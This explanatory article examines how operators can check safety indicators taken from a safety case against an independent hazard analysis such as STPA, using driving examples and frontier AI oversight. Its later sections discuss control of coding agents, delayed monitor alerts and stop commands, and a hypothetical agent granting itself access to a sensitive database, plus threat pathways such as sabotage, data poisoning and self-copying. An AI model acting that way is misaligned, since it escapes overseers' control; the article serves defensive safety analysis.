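# Checking safety indicators drawn from a safety case against an independent hazard analysis

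## Why a fully monitored safety case can still miss a hazard

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and aerospace, carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building now use them too. Engineers write most of a safety case before the system enters service, so it rests on predictions about how the system will behave and where people will use it. Operators therefore keep measuring the system in the field, and many use the safety case itself to decide what to measure.

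Drawing safety indicators from a safety case is sensible, but if the engineers left a hazard out of the argument, the operator will leave it out of the measurements too. A hazard is a system state that, in bad enough surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. A control is anything technical, human or organisational that keeps the system out of a hazard or limits the harm. One way to look for omissions is to have analysts list the hazards and controls again without starting from the argument, then compare their list with those in the argument.

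### From argument to indicators

A safety case is structured as a tree. The top is a claim such as "this car is acceptably safe on motorways". Sub-claims support it, and evidence such as test results supports the lowest sub-claims. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on but doesn't prove, for instance that customers' cars carry the same cameras as the test car. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give overly strict claims, unreliable evidence and gaps in reasoning as examples, and complain that engineers still describe defeaters inconsistently. The elements of the argument are its claims, assumptions and recorded defeaters.

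An indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold and a period or number of uses over which the operator judges it. Denney and Pai (2024) call these three parts the metric, threshold and exposure in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires such measures and calls them "safety performance indicators". Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the standard ties each indicator to a claim, which counts as violated if the measured value crosses the threshold.

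*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) gives the example of a function that recognises motorway construction sites, partly by using a neural network to find traffic cones. The claim about the network's performance rests on a test in which it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. To check the claim in operation (here, in a simulator), a monitor counts the cones within a set distance in each video frame and records a violation if the network missed at least half of them. Every ten frames, the method uses these results to update the confidence in the claim, which drops at once after violations but rises only slowly after frames without them.

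Analysts treat assumptions in much the same way, asking what people would see in the field if the assumption stopped holding. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, work through a safety case element by element in this way. To check the premise that the test platform represents the real vehicle, they monitor vehicle change reports, since a modified car can make the old test results worthless. A recorded defeater already describes what might go wrong, so the analyst only has to find a quantity that would reveal it.

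### Argument coverage

How does an operator know when there are enough indicators? The obvious number to compute is argument coverage:

argument coverage = monitorable argument elements with at least one indicator ÷ all monitorable argument elements

"Monitorable" excludes elements that no field measurement could support or refute, such as a claim that a design review took place. The following very small safety case for a cone-finding function is invented, including its thresholds.

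| Argument element | Kind | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The network finds cones within 60 metres | Claim | Frames with half or more of the cones missed: at most 1 in 1,000 |
| The training images represent the cones in use | Claim | Sites with a cone type absent from the images: at most 2 in 100 |
| Customers' cameras match the test car's | Assumption | Camera changes without a new test: none in any month |
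| Drivers use the function on motorways only | Assumption | Activations on other roads: at most 1 in 10,000 |
| Low sun may blind the camera | Defeater | Glare: at most 5 minutes per 100 hours of driving |

All five elements have an indicator, so argument coverage is 100%. Suppose the network finds a cone in good time, but the message with the cone's position reaches the steering software half a second late because another program is using too much of the processor. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres in that half-second, steering by an out-of-date picture of the lane. All five indicators stay within their thresholds, because the network found the cone, the cameras are unchanged and the road is a motorway. The safety case contains no claim about message delay, so argument coverage doesn't include the delay in its numerator or denominator.

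Improving the safety case can also lower its coverage score. If an engineer notices the problem and adds the claim "cone positions arrive within 100 milliseconds", coverage falls to five out of six, or 83%, until someone builds the sixth indicator. Deleting a claim that has no indicator would raise the score. A high score is therefore good evidence that a team has worked diligently through its own argument, but no evidence about hazards outside it. Measuring coverage of those hazards requires a denominator from outside the safety case. Reference coverage therefore measures the share of in-scope items on an independently made list that have an indicator.

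A real safety case would also have an indicator that the five-row table lacks, one on its top claim, such as crashes per million kilometres. Late messages would eventually affect this indicator. Ratiu and colleagues propose a monitor for this situation, which trips when a loss occurs although no indicator lower in the argument has registered a violation. The monitor is useful, but it trips only after a loss, and investigators must still work out which hazard was missing. UL 4600 does not accept a set made up only of such lagging indicators, which count events that have already happened. It also requires leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which give warning beforehand.

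Another possible reply is to add the claim "we have identified all the hazards" to the argument and look for its defeaters. Some arguments do include such a claim, and a forgotten hazard would then at least contradict something in the argument. But the search amounts to asking the people who wrote the hazard list what they forgot. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the search for defeaters as heavily dependent on analysts' judgement and creativity, and prone to confirmation bias. It also cites the view that a systematic search can counteract this bias. That seems right for elements already written down, where the analyst has a definite statement to challenge, but "all the hazards" is much less definite.

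### Denney and Pai's consistency condition

Denney and Pai state more exactly what it means for indicators and argument to fit together. Their aim is to keep a safety case and its live measurements in step while both change. They use two mappings:

- F takes an argument and extracts the indicators associated with it.
- G takes a set of indicators and embeds it in a skeleton argument. The skeleton has a fixed form: the consequences are acceptable because their causes are under control, and the causes are under control because the barriers work and the initial events are as rare as stated. (A barrier is a control placed on a path from a cause to a harmful event, or from that event to its consequences.)

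The condition has two lines:

F ; G ≤ I

G ; F = I

The semicolon means "and then", and I is the identity mapping, which changes nothing. The sign ≤ orders arguments by refinement, so the larger argument contains all the reasoning of the smaller one and possibly more.

The first line of the condition starts with an argument, extracts its indicators and builds a skeleton from them. The original argument must contain at least that skeleton, so every indicator has a rationale in the argument. The second line starts with the indicators. Embedding them in a skeleton and extracting them again must return the same set. Denney and Pai read this as ensuring that the indicators represent everything quantifiable in the argument, so every measurable claim should have an indicator. An operator who meets the condition has roughly 100% argument coverage and has removed the metrics that nobody can connect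 to a claim.

Both lines hold in the case of the late message. The argument contains no claim about delay, and F uses only the argument, so it extracts no indicator for delay. G uses only the indicators, so the skeleton has no claim about delay either.

If we remove one hazard and all its claims and indicators from any argument that meets the condition, and repair the rest so that it is well-formed, the shorter argument also meets the condition. Both lines apply to every well-formed argument, and neither refers to actual hazards. A set of indicators can therefore be fully consistent with its safety case and still share all its omissions.

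Denney and Pai base the structure of their arguments on a safety architecture, a model of how events lead to harm and which barriers can prevent it, which they work out for an aircraft that taxis by camera. If the architecture is complete, an argument that mirrors it has a good chance of being complete too. But the condition does not test the architecture. Denney and Pai consider only consistency with the arguments and explicitly exclude, for now, any change that would modify the architecture, such as replacing a barrier. A newly found hazard will often require such a change. They do allow new indicators, and matching changes to the argument, when new phenomena become observable in the environment, but somebody still has to notice those phenomena.

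The condition still works for tracking which parts of the safety case are monitored, but it would be a mistake to tell a reviewer that meeting it shows the operator is monitoring everything that matters.

### Omissions, monitoring gaps and poor measures

The late message is an omission, which is a hazard, control or assumption that the independent analysis lists but the argument never mentions. If the team had written the claim about message delay but not measured it, the fault would be a monitoring gap, which is an item that the argument mentions but no indicator tracks. Ratiu and colleagues expect monitoring gaps in any large safety case, because it contains more claims than anyone can feasibly track with indicators. Argument coverage works well for finding monitoring gaps, but it cannot find omissions.

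A coverage check also cannot find an indicator that measures its claim badly. The indicator counts towards coverage because it exists, but it can stay within its threshold while the claim is false. For example, if every frame given to Herd and Heinemann's cone monitor shows ten cones and the network misses four of them, recall is 60%, far below the 95.66% in the test, yet no frame reaches the one-half threshold. The monitor's logic also counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so a long drive on an empty motorway raises confidence in the cone detector even though it has had nothing to detect. Herd and Heinemann say that thresholds may need extensive tuning and validation before real use.

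On a real road, nobody has the true count of cones that a simulator provides. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with pedestrians at a crossing. The safety engineers want to know the probability that the car misses a pedestrian, but no one can measure that directly while driving. The experts on the perception system may instead offer proxies, which are the model's own estimates of its uncertainty or outside factors such as weather, time of day and speed. These may be the best measures available, but they can still look normal when the car misses a pedestrian.

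### Automated vehicles and frontier AI

Carmakers already monitor fleets along these lines. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which covers BMW's Personal Pilot L3, calls for a system that observes customers' cars for deviations from expected safety behaviour. One example is a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre, the fallback a car performs when it cannot continue as planned. The paper reports that all parameters for the BMW fleet are within the expected norms. It also acknowledges that developers may have overlooked hazardous scenarios, which normal values for the chosen parameters cannot rule out. The European project CERTAIN (2025–2028) addresses part of this problem. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), its method should detect unknown scenarios and unexpected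 responses in daily traffic.

Schubert and colleagues' process partly provides a second list before the cars are on the road. Safety engineers derive indicators downwards from requirements and safety claims, while the people who build each function work upwards from the failures they know about. Schubert and colleagues use both because systematic approaches often make implicit assumptions and miss information, which experts may spot.

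Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have taken up safety cases more recently. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. They find much of the work too focused on the moment of deployment and want hazard identification to come first, as it does in other industries. They say it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify for such a model. Their sample argument covers a list of hazards, two of which they work through: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims). If a hazard is missing from such a list, the safety case makes no claims about it and so has no indicators for it.

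Unwritten assumptions cause the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down one framework because it acknowledges that safety cases need many assumptions but doesn't state them. It suggests a developer might state, for example, that a model's written reasoning is faithful and that the model does not collude with the system monitoring it. Live indicators are even further from practical use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that self-updating safety cases at this scale will need automation, tooling standards and agreement on trusted data pipelines.

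In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, with full safety cases as the long-term aim. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the guidelines, describes the checks around that document. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all related runs takes effect. The dissent report is the nearest thing here to an independent check, but how much it can add depends on what its author starts from, because someone who begins by reading the finished safety case begins with its list of hazards.

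## Choosing a reference analysis and keeping it independent

An independent list of hazards and controls, called the reference list, has to start from something other than the safety case, such as the design, the operating records or a general theory of how accidents happen. Four established methods can produce one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a search for hazards in how controllers direct a process and get information about its state. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who devised STPA, also developed assumption-based leading indicators, which track whether the assumptions behind a design still hold. A bow-tie barrier register is a table of barriers taken from diagrams of causes and consequences. Norwegian offshore barrier management is similar, but covers crews and procedures as thoroughly as equipment.

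### Decisions to make before the analysis starts

The team should fix the scope in writing before anyone lists a hazard. Reference coverage counts only in-scope items, so a manager who can change the scope afterwards can hide an omission by excluding the missed hazard.

The system boundary matters most. For the cone-finding function, a boundary around the neural network alone would exclude the late message. Widening it to the car's whole computer would add the program that delays the message, and widening it to the repair workshop would add cameras refitted at the wrong angle. The boundary also determines whose use of the system counts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off in those chats for eleven months. An analysis limited to customers' chats could have listed the filters as a control without anyone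 asking whether they also covered contractors.

The next step is to decide which losses count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers catastrophic harm from misaligned models, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A reference list that also counted fraud or lost jobs would contain many items absent from the report, but only because its scope was wider. Someone may well think the report's scope is too narrow, but that objection is best raised before the analysis starts.

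The plan should also name the phases of operation: installation, normal running, maintenance, updates and retirement. For an AI model, it should name training and internal use as well as release. Feakins and colleagues object to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case" because development steps affect one another. For the same reason, a reference analysis that covers only the released model can miss a hazard that begins in training.

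The right level of detail is harder to settle in advance. An item as broad as "perception fails" will match something in almost any argument and so hide omissions, while a list of every possible software fault would run to thousands of lines. A workable rule is to stop at the level where one person could be responsible for the item and somebody could measure it, as with "cone position arrives late".

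Finally, the plan names the analysts, the documents they may read and the date they first see the argument. The people who know the system best have often helped write the argument, while outsiders may miss hazards that any operator could name. One compromise is to use outside analysts who interview operators and maintenance staff about the system but don't discuss the safety case with them.

### How a reference loses its independence

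The most obvious way to lose independence is to have the people who wrote the safety case also write the reference analysis. An engineer who judged a hazard negligible last year will probably leave it off the new list, and a colleague who sat through the same meetings may do the same. Hiring another organisation doesn't always solve this. METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier AI models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is a serious objection to relying on METR to restrain Anthropic, but a weaker one to using outsiders to look for omissions, because an analyst needs no authority to list a hazard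 the developer missed. For that task, social ties are a bigger problem than lack of authority if they give both groups the same idea of which risks deserve attention.

Separate teams can also produce much the same list because they read the same documents. If both start from one hazard log, a hazard missing from the log is likely to be missing from both lists. Design documents also describe the system as its designers meant people to run it, which may not be how people run it. Denney and Pai discuss "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance and no accidents follow. In their taxiing example, operators free the runway sooner by letting the aircraft stray farther before it disengages its neural network. With the paper's illustrative figures, this raises the estimated probability of running off the side of the runway from about 1.6 to 2.4 in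 100,000, although the official risk category stays the same. If operators also permit wider deviations from the centreline and later emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the original. Analysts who read only the design documents would list these controls as specified and miss the changes, which they could learn of only from operating records or the operators.

The two analyses may also share a theory of how accidents happen, which is harder to notice. Many safety cases rest on an analysis of failures, in which a part breaks, the fault spreads and a barrier fails to stop it. A second team with the same theory will go through the same parts asking how each might break. But the message can be late even when nothing is broken, since the other program may be using no more of the processor than its settings allow. An analyst who asks what happens if a command is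 based on old information has a better chance of finding this hazard. However, a team that thinks only about commands and feedback may give too little attention to physical failures such as corroded pipes.

The last way is to choose a reference that the engineers used to build the argument. Denney and Pai's aircraft illustrates this. It follows the runway centreline using a controller and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. A bow-tie diagram places causes on the left, a hazard in the middle and consequences on the right, with barriers along the paths between them. The part of the aircraft's bow-tie that Denney and Pai print has two causes: the controller malfunctions and steers away from the centreline, or the centreline markings are obscured. Either can take the aircraft too far from the centreline, which is the hazard, and then off the side of the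 runway. Four barriers are meant to prevent the hazard: runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy and perception failover. A fifth, emergency braking, is meant to stop the aircraft after the hazard has occurred.

Denney and Pai's skeleton argument follows this diagram from right to left, from the overrun back to the initial causes. Suppose a reviewer uses the same bow-tie diagram as the reference list. The printed part contains nine items: two causes, the hazard, the overrun and five barriers. All nine appear in the argument, because the engineers wrote it by going through the diagram. The reviewer would therefore report no omissions, even if the diagram had contained only three barriers.

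Suppose a mechanic refits the camera at a slightly wrong angle, so that the network's estimate of the aircraft's position is always a metre out. The markings are clear and the controller works properly, but the controller is following a false position. If the bow-tie omits camera misalignment, the argument will contain no claim about it either, and the comparison will not reveal the omission. The measured distance from the centreline will also look normal if it comes from the same camera.

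Such a comparison catches copying errors, such as a barrier added to the diagram but not to the argument. It should not count as a search for omissions. To check whether a proposed reference is circular, the reviewer can ask where the argument's hazards came from, or whether a particular item on the reference would be in the argument if it were not on the reference. A barrier register that maintenance staff have kept up for years may pass this test in part, even if it began as the safety case's bow-tie, because they will have added things they found on site.

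### Confirmation bias and Leveson's criticism

Critics of safety cases say that the format encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Their usual example is the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that people had generally assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after some thirty years of flying, and that this assumption had undermined the work on its safety case.

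Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that if a company asks engineers to show that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and tend to discount other evidence. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a related complaint about frontier AI. As Feakins and colleagues describe it, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

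Defenders reply that this describes safety cases done badly. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. If hazard identification comes first, as they want, the argument only has to explain what the engineers found and did. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed renaming them "risk cases" to change the mindset of the people writing them. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby offer another reply in Assurance 2.0, their revised method for writing safety cases, which has writers record defeaters and counter-arguments in the case itself as they go.

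These replies answer part of the criticism. Identifying hazards first makes it less likely that engineers will choose hazards to suit a conclusion, and recorded defeaters give reviewers specific objections to pursue. But an engineer who sincerely believes the system is safe can write a short hazard list before there is any argument to defend, and a defeater can only challenge a claim that someone has made. Leveson's remedy addresses this problem more directly, but she isn't neutral, because her own method is one of the main ways of applying it. Both sides argue mostly from accident inquiries and professional experience, not from controlled comparisons. A company can use a reference analysis without settling the dispute, because it can keep its safety case and still pay other people to look for what is wrong with the system.

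### Choosing among the four references

| Reference | Omissions it is good at finding | What it needs | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Unsafe interactions between parts that each work as specified; late or missing feedback | A list of losses and a model of who or what controls what | New or software-heavy systems, especially if the argument goes part by part |
| Assumption-based leading indicators | Unwritten assumptions about users, surroundings, maintenance and management | A hazard analysis, usually STPA, and people or records that can explain design decisions | Systems that will change, or whose surroundings will change, over a long life |
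| Bow-tie barrier register | Missing barriers; barriers without an owner; barriers that depend on the same part | Agreed major events, their known causes and records of the barriers in place | Familiar hazards with identifiable controls, if the argument has a different origin |
| Norwegian offshore barrier management | Human and organisational parts of barriers; conditions that weaken barriers over time | A risk analysis of the site, performance requirements, test records and access to crews | Operating sites where safety depends on both equipment and crews |

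The choice should depend heavily on which analysis the safety case was built from. If the engineers built it on STPA, a second STPA by other people is better than nothing, but a barrier register brings in a different theory of accidents. Assumption-based leading indicators would be a poor substitute for the register if the analysts reused the safety case's control model. STPA is the natural first choice for a safety case built from a bow-tie, such as Denney and Pai's.

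The available information may force a different choice. Analysts can't do a useful STPA if no one will explain the system's control structure to them, and a barrier register for a product that has never operated can only describe intended barriers.

### When the analysts should see the argument

If the analysts never see the argument, nobody can later say that they borrowed from it. But other people must then match the two lists, and they may take "stale cone position" for the same thing as a claim about detection range, a mistake the analyst who wrote the item could easily have corrected. Reading the argument can also give a good analyst new ideas.

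It therefore seems better to keep the argument from the analysts only until they have finished their list, dated it and handed over a copy that no one may edit. They then read the argument and help with the matching. They may add items then, but should mark them as later additions and leave them out of any count of what the independent analysis found. Without the dated copy, nobody can tell afterwards which items came from studying the system and which came from reading the safety case.

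Sometimes the only current description of the system is in the safety case. Someone outside the analysis can then copy out the description and operating limits for the analysts, leaving out the hazards, claims and defeaters. The operating limits still rest on assumptions, such as that drivers use the function only on motorways, so the analysts should question them.

### Language models as analysts

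The safety case's argument can be easier to keep from a language model than from a person. Unless the operator connects the model to stored memory or company files, a new session contains nothing from earlier ones, while an employee can't choose to forget last month's review meeting. The operator can also easily run the analysis several times with different documents to see which hazards depend on which source.

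The other kinds of independence are harder to secure. If engineers used a model to draft the safety case, asking the same model for the reference list is much like asking the same author, even in a new session. Running the model ten times isn't equivalent to using ten analysts, because every run shares the same training data and tendencies. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same public text, including published hazard analyses, so they may all list the standard hazards of a car and all miss one specific to this car. Prompting a model to use STPA changes the theory behind the analysis, but the model still relies on the same training.

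Independence is also harder to keep when the system under analysis is a language model. Anthropic included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment in its August report, so a model from the family under assessment reviewed its own developer's argument. The review may have produced useful criticisms, but if models of that family tend to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, the reviewer may overlook it too. It is safer to let models propose items and have people who know the system but haven't read the argument decide which belong on the list and what is missing.

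### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Reviewing the argument is different from making a second list. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, examined Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

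Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These findings are useful for judging how well the evidence supports the claims.

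Claim 7 of Anthropic's report is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic sets out eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and a model copying itself to outside computers. It supports Claim 7 largely by saying that it thought carefully and found these pathways. METR's statement of scope for its review doesn't mention a search for a ninth. METR's reviewers could have thought of one as they read, but they worked only from the report and had no separate analysis of Anthropic's systems to compare with the eight. Their agreement that the risk was low is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

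Reviewers do sometimes find omissions this way. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The reviewers criticised a staff survey for its small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". They also pointed out that the argument did not cover a substantial speed-up of AI research before full automation. This omission was close to a topic the argument covered, since a reader who sees "full automation" can easily ask about partial automation. A hazard unrelated to any of the argument's claims is much harder to find by reading the argument.

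Greater access helps reviewers test the claims. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to a reference analysis. In this pilot, METR assessed misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concentrating on "rogue deployment". METR chose that subject itself instead of starting from one developer's argument. An analyst could compare the report's findings with each company's own risk assessment to look for omissions, but only for this kind of risk.

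## Using STPA as the reference

In STPA, an accident happens when the people or programs controlling a process don't keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers could expect this, but the software requirements left it out. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

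In the four steps of an STPA, analysts define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, list the commands that would be unsafe, and work out how each could occur. Every step adds items to the reference list. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) suggests using the method to check the coverage of safety assurance for frontier AI.

A later study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), provides an example for all four steps. It analysed a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code, looking for ways the company could lose control. Losing control here means that staff can no longer reliably limit, audit, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

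### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including loss of intellectual property, revenue, and human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They define all six from the company's point of view and leave most harm to the wider public outside the analysis. Losses set the scope of the reference list and don't need their own entries.

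Hazards do need entries. Carlucci and colleagues list eight and follow one in detail, in which the company's safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the model it has deployed. For instance, a company might design its monitoring around a model that writes short functions, then give its engineers a model that works alone for a day. This is a hazard even though nothing has broken and the monitor still does what its designers intended.

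Analysts who are used to other methods often list a failure at this point, such as "the monitor crashes". Leveson and Thomas advise against it, because a crash is only one cause of a hazard, and starting from one cause makes it easy to overlook the others. They also suggest keeping to about seven to ten hazards at this level.

Analysts then turn each hazard around to get constraints, which are conditions the system has to meet. Carlucci and colleagues derive two main ones from the mismatch:

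- The safeguards must at all times match or exceed what the deployed model can do.
- If the model outgrows the safeguards, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can cover.

The first constraint only restates the hazard, so it can share the hazard's line on the reference list. The second should have its own line because it calls for a different control. A safety case may well include a claim that the company tests its safeguards before each release, but nothing about what happens if a released model turns out to be more capable than the tests showed.

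### The control structure and its feedback

The second step is to draw a diagram of the controllers (people, teams or programs), the commands they give, the processes they control and the feedback they get. Each controller bases its commands on a "process model", which is a person's belief about the state of the process or a program's stored values. Many accidents begin when the process model is wrong.

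Carlucci and colleagues draw three controllers above the company's codebase. A safety and security oversight team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. Software engineers give the agent instructions, change its permissions, and can also stop it. The third controller is the agent, which writes code and runs commands under the control of the other two.

To find out what feedback a controller needs, analysts start from its responsibilities. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's brake computer is responsible for pulsing the brakes during a skid, so it has to detect when the aircraft is skidding, which it can do from the wheel speeds. Similarly, if the oversight team is responsible for stopping a harmful agent, it needs an alert that harm is under way while there is still time to act, and confirmation that the agent has stopped. To keep the safeguards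 matched to the model, the team needs to know which model version is running and which version the last safeguard tests covered.

Each of these becomes a line on the reference list, such as "the oversight team learns of a harmful action in time to stop it". Such lines often describe a missing indicator directly, because the operator can usually count or time what a controller needs to know.

An outage at Google in 2021 shows how. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024) describes a program that lowers a service's computing quota if the service keeps using less than its quota. (SRE, site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping such services running.) The program received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and scheduled a cut to far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody was told about the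 pending cut, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect.

An analyst who asked what engineers need to know to cancel a bad cut would have written "engineers learn of pending quota cuts". The indicator would then be the number of pending cuts that would reduce a service's quota below its current use. Data on current use would have to come from a separate source, because the faulty source made the cut look harmless.

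In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes what seems to be the same outage and adds that no engineer was monitoring the indicators of the coming cut. The reference list should therefore name who receives each piece of feedback. Holthaus also reports that teams new to STPA often discover missing feedback while still drawing the diagram, because software developers tend to think harder about commands than about feedback. In one Google system, a four-box diagram was enough to show that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

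### Unsafe control actions

Next, the analysts take each command in the diagram and ask when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, shown here for the oversight team's command to stop the agent:

- **The controller doesn't give the command.** The agent is producing harmful output and the team lets it run.
- **The controller gives it when it is unsafe.** The team stops an agent that is working normally.
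- **The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output.
- **The command ends too soon or lasts too long.** This applies only to commands with a duration, so it doesn't apply to a single stop command.

Carlucci and colleagues find 22 unsafe control actions for seven commands, and choose the late stop for closer study. Each unsafe control action becomes an item on the reference list. The item should name the controller, the command and the true state of the system that makes the command unsafe. An item such as "the team doesn't stop the agent because it thinks the alert is false" already includes a cause, which makes it easy to overlook other reasons the team might fail to act.

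The late stop also needs a time limit. Leveson and Thomas leave a blank for the number in their examples, such as braking that starts more than so many seconds after touchdown. Carlucci and colleagues specify only that the stop comes after harmful output has appeared. That is enough to identify the hazard but not to build an indicator, so the reference list should include either a time limit or a note that someone still has to set one.

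In STPA, analysts must keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard already deals with it, because the safeguard might not work. In a reference analysis, removing it would also hide an omission if the safety case relies on that safeguard without mentioning it.

Empty cells in the table also need checking. Carlucci and colleagues list no timing problems for the command that replaces the agent's output with a trusted model's, although the replacement could come after the agent's code has run. They acknowledge covering only a subset of the unsafe control actions, so a company that borrows their table should try to fill the gaps before using it.

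### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action might happen, and how a safe command might still have no effect. Carlucci and colleagues use four classes of scenario, developed by Thomas:

1. The controller has correct feedback but makes the wrong decision.
2. The controller makes the wrong decision because feedback is false, late or missing.
3. The controller gives the right command, but it never arrives or nobody carries it out properly.
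4. The right command arrives, but the process doesn't respond as expected.

They highlight two scenarios for the late stop. In the first (class 1), the oversight team correctly sees that it should stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes so long that stopping it no longer helps. In the second (class 2), the warning signal exists at its source but gets delayed, queued or lost on the way to the team. Their full table links two more scenarios to the late stop. The alert may be buried among routine ones, or automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code when the stop command arrives.

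These general types come from Carlucci and colleagues, who had a language model generate about 250 specific scenarios, checked them, and then had a separate instance of the model group them into some 30 types. They are too broad for a reference list, which needs items like "the night reviewer needs a manager's approval to stop an agent" instead of "procedural delay". They are more useful as prompts to help people who know the company write specific items.

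A scenario should also keep its causes together. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake at this step is to list single factors, such as "alert delayed". A half-hour delay may do little harm if a person must approve the agent's code before anyone uses it, but a lot of harm if the code goes straight into service. Analysts who list the delay and the automatic release separately may judge each tolerable.

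*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers further prompts for this step. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) The prompts follow a simple control loop and link characteristics of AI to each place where control could fail. They cover systems in operation but don't yet fully deal with several agents working together, or with a system that modifies its own training.

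### Measures for the late stop

The obvious measure is the time from alert to intervention, which Carlucci and colleagues include among the figures that auditors should see. It is useful but can make the situation look much better than it is. They report that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it has finished, and that OpenAI gives a delay of about 30 minutes before review.

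Suppose an agent gives itself access to a sensitive database at 10:00 and works until 15:00. The monitor then reads the session and raises an alert at 15:05. A reviewer opens the alert at 15:30, waits for a manager's approval, and revokes the access at 15:50. The time from alert to intervention is 45 minutes, but the agent has access for 350 minutes. Slow feedback accounts for 330 of those minutes and the approval for 20, so removing the approval step would barely help.

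In this example, the stop command could not have come in time because monitoring began only when the session ended. The company would need a monitor that works during the session, or a control that blocks the agent's changes until someone has reviewed them. The main indicator should therefore measure the time from the harmful action until someone has contained the harm, whether by stopping the agent, blocking its code or revoking its access.

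An operator can't measure this time from real alerts alone, because a harmful action that the monitor misses produces no alert. Drills avoid this problem because staff plant harmful actions at known times and count any that nobody notices as exceeding the limit. Such drills should be practical, since developers already run tests in which they instruct an agent to sabotage code.

The table turns the case into reference items and candidate indicators. The thresholds are invented.

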